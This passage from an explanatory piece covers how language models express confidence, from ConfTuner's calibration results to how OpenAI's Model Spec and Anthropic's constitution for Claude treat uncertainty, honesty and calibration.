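Training a model to state percentages can also improve how it expresses confidence in words. After ConfTuner's training, the Llama model's free-form phrases, such as "I'm fairly certain", ranked answers about as well as its percentages did. However, GPT-4o had to translate the phrases into numbers first, and their calibration error was higher (0.148 against 0.108). A percentage may be as inaccurate as a phrase, but two readers will agree on what it means.

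### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write down how their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline-level default in the February 2025 version and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule. Guidelines are easier to override than user-level rules because context alone can override them.

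Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says honesty includes being "calibrated". Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official bodies. The constitution also says it is a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people, so a model that hedged everything would not meet its standard.

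Under the same passage, Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". This assumes that the model has a degree of confidence to convey, and it is not settled whether it does. The standard also differs from calibration. If a model were settled on Sydney and reported 95%, it would be conveying its confidence accurately, but 95% would be far too high an estimate of the chance that the answer is right.
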